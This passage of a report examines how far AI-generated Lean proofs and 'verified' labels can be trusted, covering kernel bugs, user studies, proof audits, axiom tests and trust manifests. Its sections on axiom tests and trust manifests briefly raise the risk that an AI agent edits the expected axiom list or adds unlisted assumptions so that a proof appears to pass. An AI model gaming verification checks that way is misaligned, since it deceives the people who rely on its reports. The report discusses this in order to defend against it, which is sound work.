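DeMillo and Lipton list everything they say a mathematician must trust, starting with the AI's reasoning and its translation into Lean. Neither belongs on the list if the question is whether the formal theorem is true, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the AI arrived at it. The kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system do belong there. DeMillo and Lipton are right that the bugs of 2026 were serious, and that one false lemma in a shared library could support any number of false theorems. They say that nanoda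 missed the Collatz "disproof" because of shared blind spots, but the bugs in the two checkers were unrelated. Their warning also applies less to a proof accepted by several checkers, some of which have correctness proofs of their own.

The most persuasive argument is that even a perfect formal proof is of limited use, because it conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and teaches nobody a new technique. One proposal is for AI companies to send someone to present a result at an American Mathematical Society meeting and take questions. This would be a good test of whether anyone can explain the result, but a poor test of whether a 17-million-line proof is correct, since no speaker could go through it.

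DeMillo and Lipton go too far in saying that an unreadable proof has effectively no use. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". They reply that such theorems remain valid whether or not the hypothesis holds. That is true, but someone who wants to know how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value can use the conclusion only after learning that the hypothesis is true, which even an unreadable proof could establish.

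### Whether accepting a Lean check is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians have the rare luxury of being able to doubt every step of an argument until they have convinced themselves, as Descartes recommended. Lean mechanises this scepticism, but someone who sees only its result has not been sceptical themselves. Friedman would not say that he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them.

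Most people who cite a Lean proof neither run the checkers nor read their code, so they are relying on authority. Mathematicians rely on authority for ordinary papers too. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. A reader who doubts a referee usually can't see the report, let alone repeat the work. By contrast, Sutherland published instructions for rechecking the Riemann proof with con-leche, which takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 GB of memory.

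Repeating the check gives the reader a better reason to trust the verdict, but not the conviction Friedman has in mind. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a line meeting a circle in three points will fail and be convinced. Lean could instead check the algebra. Substituting the line's equation into the circle's gives a quadratic, which has at most two solutions. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would know the claim was true but might never form the picture.

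### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share, so that readers have a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They therefore deny that Alpöge's code is a proof in the full sense. This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof", since their main complaint would remain even if every checker were perfect. A mathematician can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a premise, but adapting the method to another problem requires knowing how it works.

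That work began almost at once. On 25 November a rewritten version proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. A 265-page guide for human readers reduced the central inequality to thirteen assumptions, which it did not prove. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to produce a readable proof. Knowing that the proof is correct makes this easier, because anyone who gets stuck can look for the missing idea without wondering whether the theorem is false.

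OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős in May 2026 was checked the older way, by people. On the day it was announced, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Readers therefore got the theorem together with the reasons it is true. The mathematicians could do this because the argument was short enough for a few specialists to absorb quickly.

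Formal proof can also help mathematicians understand their own work. Mitchell Taylor, who studies differential equations, explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) that a paper of more than 100 pages often has five or six nearly separate parts. He has AI formalize a part as a checkpoint, which lets him take more risks with the rest. He says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI had formalized his papers correctly. Authors have an advantage in checking this because they already know what their theorems are supposed to mean.

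### What journals and institutions require

No major mathematics journal seems to have published a rule on whether a Lean check can replace part of refereeing, or on what authors should submit with such a check. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines make authors primarily responsible for the correctness of their papers, which presumably includes any formal proof they rely on. The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* accepted Loeffler and Stoll's article after three and a half months and published it. Human reviewers check new contributions to Mathlib, but a proof can build on Mathlib without being added to it, as Alpöge's did.

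Other groups have begun to set expectations for AI companies. OpenAI says it drew on recommendations from an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which calls for open science and human authorship. De Toffoli and Duede report that many people think AI companies have not followed it.

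Some referees already require formalization before they will read a paper. Hiroki Fukui, the forensic psychiatrist who wrote *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, submitted a claimed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought an error likely, declined to look for it, and advised him to formalize the argument in Lean first. When he tried, he could not formalize one step. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, but he needed to show that their values are never square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t = 0. The reviewer avoided searching a 60-page manuscript, and Fukui learned exactly what he had left to prove.

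The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Lean code on a personal website would not seem to meet the publication requirement, even if multiple proof checkers accept it.

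## What studies of users show about labels, explanations and confidence

People choosing an app advertised as "formally verified" usually can't rerun the checkers or ask someone who has, as mathematicians who doubted the Riemann proof could. Researchers have studied how these users, car engineers, students and people who verify software for a living respond to verified results. Most of these studies recorded what people said they believed or would do. Calibration is harder to study because researchers have to compare how much people trusted a result with how much trust it deserved.

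### What people take a "verified" label to mean

In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 15 people, only two of whom had a technical background. Ten used a version of the password manager Bitwarden to which the researchers had added explanations and a green icon meaning "formally verified", and five used the ordinary version. The icon appeared beside the password vault, the main password box, the password generator and the clipboard settings. Nothing in the modified version was verified, but the researchers told participants only that some verified features were not fully implemented.

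When the researchers asked the ten participants what the icon meant, five mentioned formal verification and five mentioned security, for example that the passwords were safe. Six said that the generator and the password storage were verified, three thought that the whole product was, and one didn't know. One of the three explained that the icon had appeared in several places. This participant mistook the verification boundary by reading labels on single features as a claim about the whole product. The study can't show how common this mistake is, because it had only ten participants, all from the researchers' own network. Participants also said they would trust a verified password manager more, but the paper gives no figures for this.

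The researchers then surveyed 200 people online, with an average age of 26. To avoid jargon, they replaced "formally verified" with "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". Participants said whether this and six other qualities would make them more willing to use a password manager.

| Quality of the password manager | Agreed that it would make them more willing |
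|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Comes with tutorials or other support | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

The researchers invented the Password Manager Security Group to test whether people would agree with anything that sounded good, and 153 of the 200 participants did. Only 20 more people supported mathematical correctness, so much of its support may come from the same readiness to agree. The question also described the features as trustworthy, whereas a real label would have to persuade people of that. Since every participant saw the same list, the survey can't show how much a "verified" label changes people's choices. It also measured only stated willingness, because participants didn't have to entrust a password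 to anything.

Sixty-seven people mentioned mathematics when asked for their reasons, and one of them said that "mathematics doesn't lie". More than half of participants mentioned security. Some expected the program to create stronger passwords, which may be unrelated to what a proof covers.

The survey also described eight failures and asked whether each would make people stop using a password manager. While 96% would stop if an attacker could read the whole vault, only 54.5% would stop if the generator ignored a request for at least two digits. Carreira and colleagues cite an earlier project that verified password generation from rules like the one about digits. A company that built a product on such work could truthfully advertise that password generation was formally verified, even though this is the property whose failure users mind least. Anyone who thought the label covered the whole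 product would wrongly assume that the vault had been proved secure.

### Explaining a failed check

Engineers see more of a verification result than a label, but they may not understand it. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch, a German company that makes car systems, all of whom had some experience of formal methods. Thirty (73%) said it was at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications, and 18 found formal notation hard to understand, while 14 found it easy. Even so, 35 (85%) thought formal verification would definitely or probably make systems safer. One safety engineer warned that people often think they have understood a formula when they are using it wrongly.

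Researchers developed a way to explain failed checks from a model checker, a program that explores the states a design can reach, and tested it on 13 engineers who knew formal methods. When a design can violate its specification, the model checker reports a counterexample, a sequence of states that shows how the violation happens.

In the first round, the engineers studied an airbag design using the model checker's raw output, a long formula followed by lists of variables and their values. In the second, they studied a power steering design with two redundant channels, using an explanation that listed the parts with conflicting requirements and restated the requirements in something close to English. The explanation also showed that one channel was "Passive" in the third state when it should have been "Master". In each round, the engineers had to identify the inconsistent parts, explain the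 cause and suggest a fix. They also rated their own understanding and confidence.

Kaleeswaran and colleagues report that the engineers understood the faults well with the explanation, and that most found it better and quicker than the raw output. Eleven of the 13 did not find the first task, an airbag design, difficult, but seven called the second, a steering design, difficult, so an easier second task can't account for these results. Practice might, because everyone saw the explanation in the second round. The study had no control group because the researchers did not expect to find 30 or 40 suitable engineers within the company.

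The rating questions also changed between rounds. In the first round, engineers rated whether the output made them "confident" that they understood the fault, and in the second, whether the explanation made them "more confident". Someone who agreed with both statements might have been equally confident each time. The questions about causes and fixes are a better measure of understanding. But the model checker was right that the design had a fault in both rounds, so the study can't show whether an explanation helps engineers notice a wrong verdict.

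A study of students gives more detail about why explanations fail. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language. The system translates each step into Lean and tries to prove it. It then translates the Lean version back into English, without using the student's text, and shows the result beside the original step. A green mark means Lean accepted the step. The researchers watched 23 students on an advanced linear algebra course use the system for about 90 minutes each, and experts later reviewed all 137 proofs the students submitted.

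The experts judged that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps explained the actual mistake. When every step was right but the proof was unfinished, messages based on Lean's errors explained the gap in only 3 of 13 cases, while hints based on the steps the course expected explained it in 11. Lean often fails on a detail much smaller than the step a student has in mind, so the student may not understand the error even when it is put in plain English.

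A poor explanation can make people reject a correct verdict. One student's proof used the norm of a matrix, a measure of its size, without specifying which of several possible norms it meant. LeanSide reported that the norm was not defined. The student was sure that matrices have norms, and a web search seemed to confirm it. The student went back and read the search result properly only after getting another message, which said that a matrix can't equal a number.

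### When a "verified" verdict raises confidence

The students rated their confidence in each proof from 1 to 5 before submitting it, and discussed the feedback afterwards. When LeanSide verified a whole proof that a student had doubted, the student's confidence rose only as they checked whether each translated step matched the intended meaning. One student who had rated a proof 2 was surprised when LeanSide accepted it, and became more confident after checking every step and reading a note that filled in the details of the doubtful step.

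The students were right to wait, because Lean checks the translation, and its result supports the student's own proof only if the translation is faithful. But the evidence for this pattern is mainly remarks by a handful of students. Guo and colleagues give no average ratings and had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much confidence the checking added, or whether students would have become just as confident by rereading their proofs without LeanSide.

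Lean code also reassured students who didn't find it useful to read. At the end of each session, the researchers gave students a five-minute introduction to Lean and showed them the code for one of their steps. Twenty of the 23 said it was useful to know the code was there, but that they learned nothing more that they needed from reading it. One trusted the system more "because I know there is code behind".

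The other three learned something from the comments in the code. One found that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled 0, which was not the reason the student had in mind. Another found that a step was circular, because the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to establish it.

### What practitioners trust and what they recheck

People who verify software for a living tend to trust proofs and review the specifications and code around them. Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users and found that those who reviewed code generally did not reread proofs that Dafny had accepted. One said that "there is no need to look over somebody else's proof". Reviewers gave most attention to the specification, then to the implementation, and then to the code that Dafny generates in languages such as Java. One participant reviewed only what Dafny assumes without proof, mainly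 the specifications of outside libraries. Another had seen someone change a library's code without updating the specification that the proofs relied on.

The specification for the price calculation mentioned earlier requires a percentage of no more than 100 but guarantees only that the result is at least 0, which would also be true for a percentage of 500. One participant advised reviewers to look for such unnecessary requirements, because they suggest that the specification guarantees too little. Here, the author probably also meant to guarantee that the result would not exceed the original price.

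Every participant who had built a substantial verified system also tested it. One participant had verified a small routine, but a test failed because Dafny had generated the wrong code from it. Another participant's team tested its verified program extensively with generated inputs, then ran it for months alongside the system it was to replace. The two systems gave different answers in seven or eight cases. A proof can't rule out such differences unless the specification captures everything that users of the old system depend on.

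Five of the 14 read the generated code. Three did so regularly because they trusted Dafny's translation less than they would trust an ordinary compiler. The other two read it only when something went wrong or needed to run faster.

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct with automatic verifiers or proof assistants, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Thirteen recommended combining proofs with tests or other checks, or had done so. Eight said connecting verified code to unverified code was a major difficulty, often because the proof assumes things about the unverified code that nobody has checked. Nine described automatic tools as black boxes. One said that after a successful proof "you're not quite done yet", because the specification might be wrong, and another found specifications harder to understand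 than code.

Fifteen participants had trouble explaining verification to people outside the field. One felt the only choices were to ask for trust or to "lay out all the issues". The makers of a verified password manager would face the same choice when designing a label.

The practitioners tend to recheck the parts of verified systems where people have found faults, such as specifications, generated code and connections to unverified code. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has high functional specificity. But both interview studies rely on people's own accounts of their work, and people may describe their best habits. Seventeen of the 30 people in the study by Brugger and colleagues develop tools that they use, which could make them more favourable to verification. Neither study measured how many mistakes the rechecking caught or missed.

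### Higher confidence and better calibration

The LeanSide study comes closest to measuring calibration, because both students and experts judged the system's output. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the steps it translated faithfully and 83% of those it did not. They agreed on 91% of accurate feedback and 99% of inaccurate feedback.

Only 40 of the 1,155 steps that experts could classify had unfaithful translations. If the students' rates of agreement held for all the steps, their judgments would divide roughly like this:

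| | Student accepts the translation | Student rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (1,115 steps) | 970 | 145 |
| Unfaithful (40 steps) | 7 | 33 |

Fewer than 1% of the translations that students accepted would then be wrong, but only about 19% of those they rejected would be. The students leaned towards caution, which takes extra time but seldom leads to a false belief.

Translations of incorrect steps were less reliable than the overall figures suggest. Of the 117 steps where the student's mathematics was wrong, 22 were translated unfaithfully, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct steps. LeanSide's translator has to produce a statement that compiles, and in 12 cases it did so by repairing a small mistake without flagging it, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean might then verify the repaired step, and the student would see a green mark beside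 the faulty one.

These repairs could help students who noticed them. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake because the verified version differed from what they had written. But in three cases they did not notice that a translation was unfaithful, usually because the step was green and they were busy with steps that had error messages. LeanSide requires students to confirm every translation before they hand in the assignment, and most waited until then to check.

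LeanSide also marked 15 of 56 correct proofs as wrong or incomplete. Students usually recognised these errors when they were sure of the step in question. One explained that judging a single step is much easier than judging a whole proof.

All these mistakes arose naturally, so there were few to study. None of the studies described here planted a wrong specification or a false verdict and counted how often users caught it. The experiment by Siu and colleagues comes closer, since half of its specifications were faulty and participants often missed the faults. But the participants saw no verdict from a tool, so the experiment can't show whether a "verified" label would have made them more or less careful.

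Evidence of higher confidence is no substitute for such an experiment. Suppose that a share g of verified results support what users want to do with them, and that a label makes users more likely to accept any result by an amount d, whether or not it supports them. The share of right decisions then changes by

dg − d(1 − g) = d(2g − 1)

If d is 20 percentage points and 90% of results support the intended use, the share of right decisions rises by 16 points. If only 30% do, it falls by 8 points. Confidence rises by the same amount in both cases, and users get no better at telling which results to rely on. To detect that kind of improvement, researchers would need to measure separately how often users accept results that support their decision and how often they accept results that don't, then check whether the label widens the gap.

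## What should be documented about a single verified result

Users can't tell from the word "verified" whether a result supports what they plan to do with it. They could tell from a written record if it covered the ways verified results mislead people.

*Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Mark Adams, 2016) gives six reasons to doubt a large formal proof. The files may not combine to produce the final theorem. The formal statement may be wrong, or an added axiom may cause a contradiction. The proof assistant may accept an invalid step or display formulas in a misleading way. Results from separate sessions may not fit together. For verified software, the running program may also differ from what was proved.

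| How a result can mislead | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean what readers think | The claim in plain words beside the formal statement, and who compared them |
| The proof depends on something unproved | The axioms, and the theorem's own assumptions |
| A tool made a mistake | The trusted base, the tool versions and the checks run |
| Separate parts of the proof don't fit together | The result of checking the whole project at once |
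| The proof covers only some of the code that runs | The verification boundary, and the share of code inside it |
| A caller or a computer breaks a condition of the proof | Assumptions about callers and the environment |
| Nobody else can repeat the check | Instructions for rerunning it, and the machine it needs |
| Readers take a limited result for a broader one | What the result does not show |

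### Auditing the Kepler proof

Adams proposed that an independent expert should audit every major formal proof, and tried his method on the main part of Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The audit has three stages:

1. Rerun the proof in the original proof assistant. This took Adams about 3.5 hours in HOL Light on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory.
2. Export every proof step and replay the steps in a system that the auditor trusts. Exporting took about 7 hours. Adams replayed the steps in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant from his own company, in about 6 hours, and again in HOL Light in about half an hour.
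3. Examine what the trusted system now contains: its display settings, its axioms, the final theorem and the definitions that the theorem uses.

Both systems displayed the same theorem, and no axioms had been added to HOL Zero. But the theorem had three assumptions, which other parts of Flyspeck establish. One of them covers about 23,000 inequalities that take roughly 5,000 hours to process, and Adams did not rerun that work. It would therefore be accurate to record that he audited a proof that the Kepler conjecture follows from three further results, but not that he audited the whole Kepler proof.

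Adams examined the finished theorem because problems are hard to find in the proof scripts. To show this, he printed a fragment of Flyspeck in which he had changed an exponent from 2 to 4. The change made the theorem false, but he got HOL Light to accept it by adding a few words that called `eval`, a function already in the project that could turn any value into a theorem. The scripts use the same name for unrelated things more than 30 times, so even a reader who knew about the function could miss the one harmful use. The fragment would not have built in the version of HOL Light he used for exporting. He advised auditors to assume malicious intent, partly because Flyspeck had offered cash bounties for about 700 lemmas.

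The audit also shows why a record needs the informal claim as well as the formal one. Flyspeck's formal statement is that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of sphere centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

Adams concluded that the formula matched the usual claim about the density of infinite packings. A year later, Scharf objected after comparing the same formula with the stronger claim that a single constant c works for all packings. Both were right, so calling a formula "faithful" means little unless the record states the claim the reviewer compared it with.

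A record should also name the people who made the comparison, what they read, and any connection they have with the authors. Adams did not consider his audit proper because he had been involved in Flyspeck. He read the definition of a packing but left the definitions of a ball, distance and the size of a set for a full audit.

If these readers worked from formulas on a screen, the record should also name the program that displayed them. HOL Light allows spaces and symbols in a variable's name. Adams named a variable `!y. y` and proved the trivial theorem that some x equals this variable. HOL Light displayed the theorem as `?x. !y. y = x`, which reads as "some x equals every y" because `!` means "for all".

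### Axioms and other assumptions

A later edit to a project can make its documented list of axioms wrong. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) proposes turning the list into an automatic test. The proof's author writes down the axioms that `#print axioms` should report for a theorem, and `#guard_msgs` makes the build fail if the actual list differs. The paper's project does this for all 56 of its declarations. If someone replaced the proof of an early lemma with `sorry`, `sorryAx` would appear in the list for every theorem that depends on that lemma, and the build would fail.

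This protects honest authors from accidents, but an AI agent that can edit the proof can usually edit the expected list too. The recipient therefore still needs to compare the axioms with their own list, as comparator does.

An axiom list also omits anything that the theorem itself assumes. A theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can have a clean list. The paper's theorem is about games in which players commit to cooperating, and it assumes that an outside service reports their intentions truthfully. None of the 56 lists contains this assumption. The paper therefore names it `TrustedOracle` so that readers can find it easily, and includes one example that meets it and one that doesn't, which shows that it rules something out. A record should give such assumptions the same prominence as the axioms.

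### The trusted base and the trust manifest

Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed proofs about zkVMs, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. They divide the trusted base of such a result into two parts. The first is the gap between the model in the proof and the code that runs. The second is the verification tools, axioms and theorem statements. They think people are more likely to leave out items from the second part.

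Sometimes a project assumes a property without proving it. OpenVM, one of the zkVMs in the review, splits its rules among separate components, such as one for addition and one for memory. Its developers' proofs assume that the mechanism linking these components is sound. Someone told only that the developers had proved the rules correct might not realise that nobody had proved this mechanism sound.

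Philipp's zero-trust project attaches a trust manifest to everything it verifies. The manifest lists every place where a proof skips something, such as a `sorry` in Isabelle or an `assume` in Verus. It also lists each unverified program that reads input or prints results, and each tool whose output nothing checks. Every item comes with a justification. A separate program compares the skipped steps in the code with the manifest and fails if they differ, so an AI agent can't add an assumption without listing it. The project never reports a result as "verified" without its manifest.

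Documentation for a verified result should list even the few lines of code that print the verdict. In testing, an early version of one checker still passed verification after its commands for reporting success and failure were swapped, and it then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The proof now covers the choice between the commands but not the code that does the printing, so the manifest includes a fingerprint of that code, which changes if anyone edits it.

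A program can find a skipped step because the step has a recognisable name. It can't determine whether the justification is good, and it may not detect a missing entry for a parser. No one outside the project signs the manifests either, so recipients have to trust the sender or rebuild the result themselves.

### The boundary and the wording of the claim

The developers of Jolt, another zkVM, have written unusually precise documentation for a small piece of verified software. They used HOL Light to prove that certain machine instructions add, subtract and multiply correctly modulo a large prime. Jolt's *Trust boundary and review guide* gives four words fixed meanings:

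| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | HOL Light derives the claim from a model of the exact instructions | Multiplication gives the right answer for every pair of valid inputs |
| Checked | A tool compares two things and rejects unexpected differences | A compiled Linux function has the same bytes as the proved code |
| Tested | A program tries selected cases | A million random multiplications |
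| Trusted | The claim assumes that something works | The compiler handles other copies of the code correctly |

These distinctions let the guide give a different answer for each system. On Linux, the optimised test function matches the proved code byte for byte. On Intel Macs, the compiler adds instructions at the start and end of the function, which a tool checks but the proof does not cover. Windows passes values to functions differently, so the proof about calling the function does not apply there.

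The guide also states that the arithmetic requires both inputs to be smaller than the prime and the processor to support any optional instructions the program uses. It does not claim that secrets are safe from leaking through the program's running time.

According to the guide, there should be a further record before anyone claims that a finished program uses the proved arithmetic. This record should include the exact versions of Jolt, the compiler and the proof tools, along with fingerprints of the proved code and the proof log. It should also give the location of the instructions in the finished program, evidence that the program reaches them, and a list of the operations the claim does not cover.

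Nobody has yet done this inspection for the current version of Akita, a program that uses Jolt's arithmetic. An inspection of an earlier build found many additions and multiplications that followed the same pattern as the proved code, but the theorem did not apply to them because the compiler had chosen different registers (the processor's small storage slots).

The guide supplies wording for claims. Developers may write that "HOL Light proves functional correctness of these exact instruction bytes", adding the processor model and the condition on inputs. They may not shorten this to "the final binary is verified". Cryspen also narrowed the claims in its libcrux documentation, but only after outsiders had found bugs.

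For larger software, a record should also give the share of code that the proof covers. This figure can mislead if readers don't know which lines it counts. Suppose 6,000 of a library's 10,000 lines are verified, so its developers report 60% coverage. If the phone version uses 4,000 of the library's lines and only 1,000 of those are verified, coverage for phone users is 25%. The record should give a separate figure for each installable version and state which lines it counts.

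### A record for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic described its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in a short announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, and a longer account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Kevin Buzzard wrote about it in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) and in a later Xena post about Lean checks. The record below combines these sources. "Blank" marks information that none of them seems to give, though the project's public repository has pages on verification and limitations that may fill some of the gaps.

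| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in plain words | No positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2 |
| Formal statement | One line of Lean, written by people. Blank: the text of the line |
| Who compared them | Comparator matched the statement with a reference file that imports only Mathlib. The project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem. Buzzard reviewed the proof. Blank: who read the reference file |
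| Size | About 13 million lines, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas |
| Axioms | `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, with no `sorry` |
| Other assumptions | None |
| Trusted base | Blank: no list. It would include Lean's logic, the kernels, comparator, Mathlib's definitions and the computers used |
| Verification boundary, share of code, callers | Not applicable, because the theorem is not about a program |
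| Tool versions | The project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. Blank: the exact versions of Lean, comparator and nanoda used for the final checks |
| Checks run | 18 August: recompiled every theorem outside the original platform. 19 August: built everything as one project. Later: comparator, including a full recheck by Lean's kernel, and nanoda with small changes for speed. Blank: dates of the later checks |
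| Who ran them | Anthropic. Buzzard also compiled the code, on a machine that Anthropic lent him. Blank: any outside run of nanoda |
| How to rerun them | The code is public. A clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. Blank: time and memory for nanoda |
| What the result does not show | That the well-known theorems used along the way hold in general, or that Wiles's paper is correct as written. Nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics |

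The missing line of Lean is easy to supply in substance, because the project also proves Mathlib's version. Written out in full, that version is:

`∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Buzzard's faulty example lacks the three conditions that exclude 0. A reader who sees this line beside the plain claim can compare the two in under a minute, so it is odd that neither of Anthropic's documents includes a formal statement.

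The build of 19 August addressed Adams's worry about separate parts. Anthropic's agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which compiles each proof separately and takes the theorems it uses as given. If two proofs each used the other's theorem, both would pass, but neither theorem would be proved. Building everything as a single project rules this out, because Lean lets a proof use only theorems that it has already accepted.

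The longer account lists "2 independent external checkers", comparator and nanoda. This slightly overstates their independence, because comparator rechecked the proof with Lean's own kernel, so nanoda was the only separately written kernel. A record that lists kernels by name avoids this problem.

The blank version numbers matter because on 21 August Lean's developers released fixes for several kernel bugs, one of which nanoda shared. Anthropic had already finished the first two checks, and its documents do not show whether the later ones used fixed versions of both kernels. A proof that wasn't written to exploit such a bug is very unlikely to trigger it, but a cautious reader could use the version numbers to decide whether to run the checks again. Rerunning them takes a lot of computation, since one clean build uses about 563 core-hours.

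The last row matters more for most readers. The proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. It contains theorems named after Ribet, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell, but only in the special cases the argument needs. The repository's limitations page warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. Someone who searched the code for "Ribet" could find a theorem that Lean had accepted and cite it as the general result, which the repository does not prove.

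### Why each entry needs a date

Twenty-five minutes after the last piece of the Fermat proof was in place, one of Anthropic's AI agents told the team that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Two days later, after the single build, that description was out of date. Someone reading an undated copy of the message would think the check was still pending.

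Entries can also go out of date when a tool changes how it reports something. Lean's reference manual describes how the axiom list has reported proofs that rely on a compiled program:

| Lean version | How the axiom list shows that a tactic used a compiled program |
|---|---|
| Up to 4.28 | A single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| 4.29 to 4.34 | A separate axiom for each computation, with `_native` in its name |
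| From 4.35 | The same, and `Lean.trustCompiler` no longer exists |

Suppose a company wrote a script in 2025 that rejects any proof depending on `Lean.trustCompiler`. After an upgrade to Lean 4.29, the script would accept new proofs that rely on the compiler in the same way. A script that accepts only the three standard axioms would still reject them. The number of axioms can mislead too. A proof with 40 computations that rely on the compiler lists one extra axiom in the old format and 40 in the new one, although it relies on the compiler just as much. If a project tests its axiom lists automatically, its build would fail after the upgrade even if nobody had changed the proof.

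If someone finds a bug later, readers can also compare the recorded version number with the tool's list of known bugs to see whether that version is affected. For example, the bug behind Trail of Bits's fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Without a version number, readers may not be able to compile the proof. When Anthropic moved the Fermat project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repairs.

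New entries should not replace old ones. The entry "Accepted by nanoda in August" remains true even if someone later finds a bug in that version of nanoda. A new entry can record the bug and the result of a new check.

### What to put first

A complete record is long. Jolt's guide is well over a thousand words, though it covers only a few arithmetic operations. Most readers will probably stop early, and journalists repeat what is near the top. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, for example, repeated the three axioms and the match with Mathlib's statement from Anthropic's announcement. Someone who read only the main text of that announcement would not learn that the famous theorems inside the proof are special cases.

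The bound from the start of this reference suggests how to choose the opening lines: they should deal with whichever is likeliest, a wrong statement, a wrong checker or use outside the scope. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means stating who has read the definitions. For Jolt, it means stating that the proof does not cover the finished program. For the Fermat proof, the statement is short and familiar, so the main risk is that people will cite the theorems inside it. Its opening could be:

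By September 2026, Lean's own kernel and one separately written kernel had accepted a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody has refereed it as mathematics. It proves the theorems of Ribet, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell only in special cases, so it can't be cited for the general versions.

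The rest can go in an appendix, much of which a program can write:

| Field | Where it belongs | Can a program produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim, and what the result does not show | First lines | An AI system can draft them, but a person should check them |
| Who compared the claim with the formal statement | First lines | No |
| Axioms and other assumptions | First lines if unusual, otherwise the appendix | It can list them, but a person has to explain them |
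| Boundary and share of code | First lines for software | It can count lines, but a person has to decide which ones to count |
| Trust manifest | Appendix | It can find skipped steps, but not justify them |
| Versions, fingerprints, dates and results of checks | Appendix | Yes |
| Instructions for rerunning | Appendix | It can test that they work |

Some of this material already exists once a proof has been checked. According to Reservoir, comparator reads its settings from a small file that lists the trusted statement, the submitted proof, the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. Publishing that file with the output would fill in several fields without extra work. Jolt's proof runner produces a similar record after each clean run, but the record is unsigned, so a reader has to trust its source or repeat the run.

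An automatically generated record can be accurate but may not contain what the reader needs. One for OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture could show a successful build, clean axioms and a matching statement, but only for Corollary 5.4. *Verification Overview*, a status page for another Lean project, reports that 1,659 of 1,688 theorems, or 98%, are "fully proved". The other 29 contain a `sorry`, and so do four definitions. The percentage does not show whether the project's main theorem depends on any of these 33 gaps, but a list of that theorem's axioms would.

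## What should be documented about the tool itself

A tool's documentation should list the bugs people find in each version and the kinds of input the tool handles badly. A record of one result can name the tool and its version, but it can't list those inputs or any bugs found later. Many users want to learn from the documentation how reliable the tool is, but "reliable" can mean four different things.

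### Four meanings of reliability

| What users may mean | How people measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: whatever the tool reports as proved really follows | Invalid proofs that the tool should reject, generated inputs, known bugs | Lean's official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena |
| Success rate: the tool finds a proof when one exists | Share of a set of problems solved within a time limit | Z3 answered 99.8% of the Verus queries in Shah and colleagues' test within 60 seconds |
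| Stability: a proof that passes today will pass after an upgrade | Share of existing proofs that need changes for a new version | 26% of Anthropic's Fermat files changed between Lean 4.30 and 4.33 |
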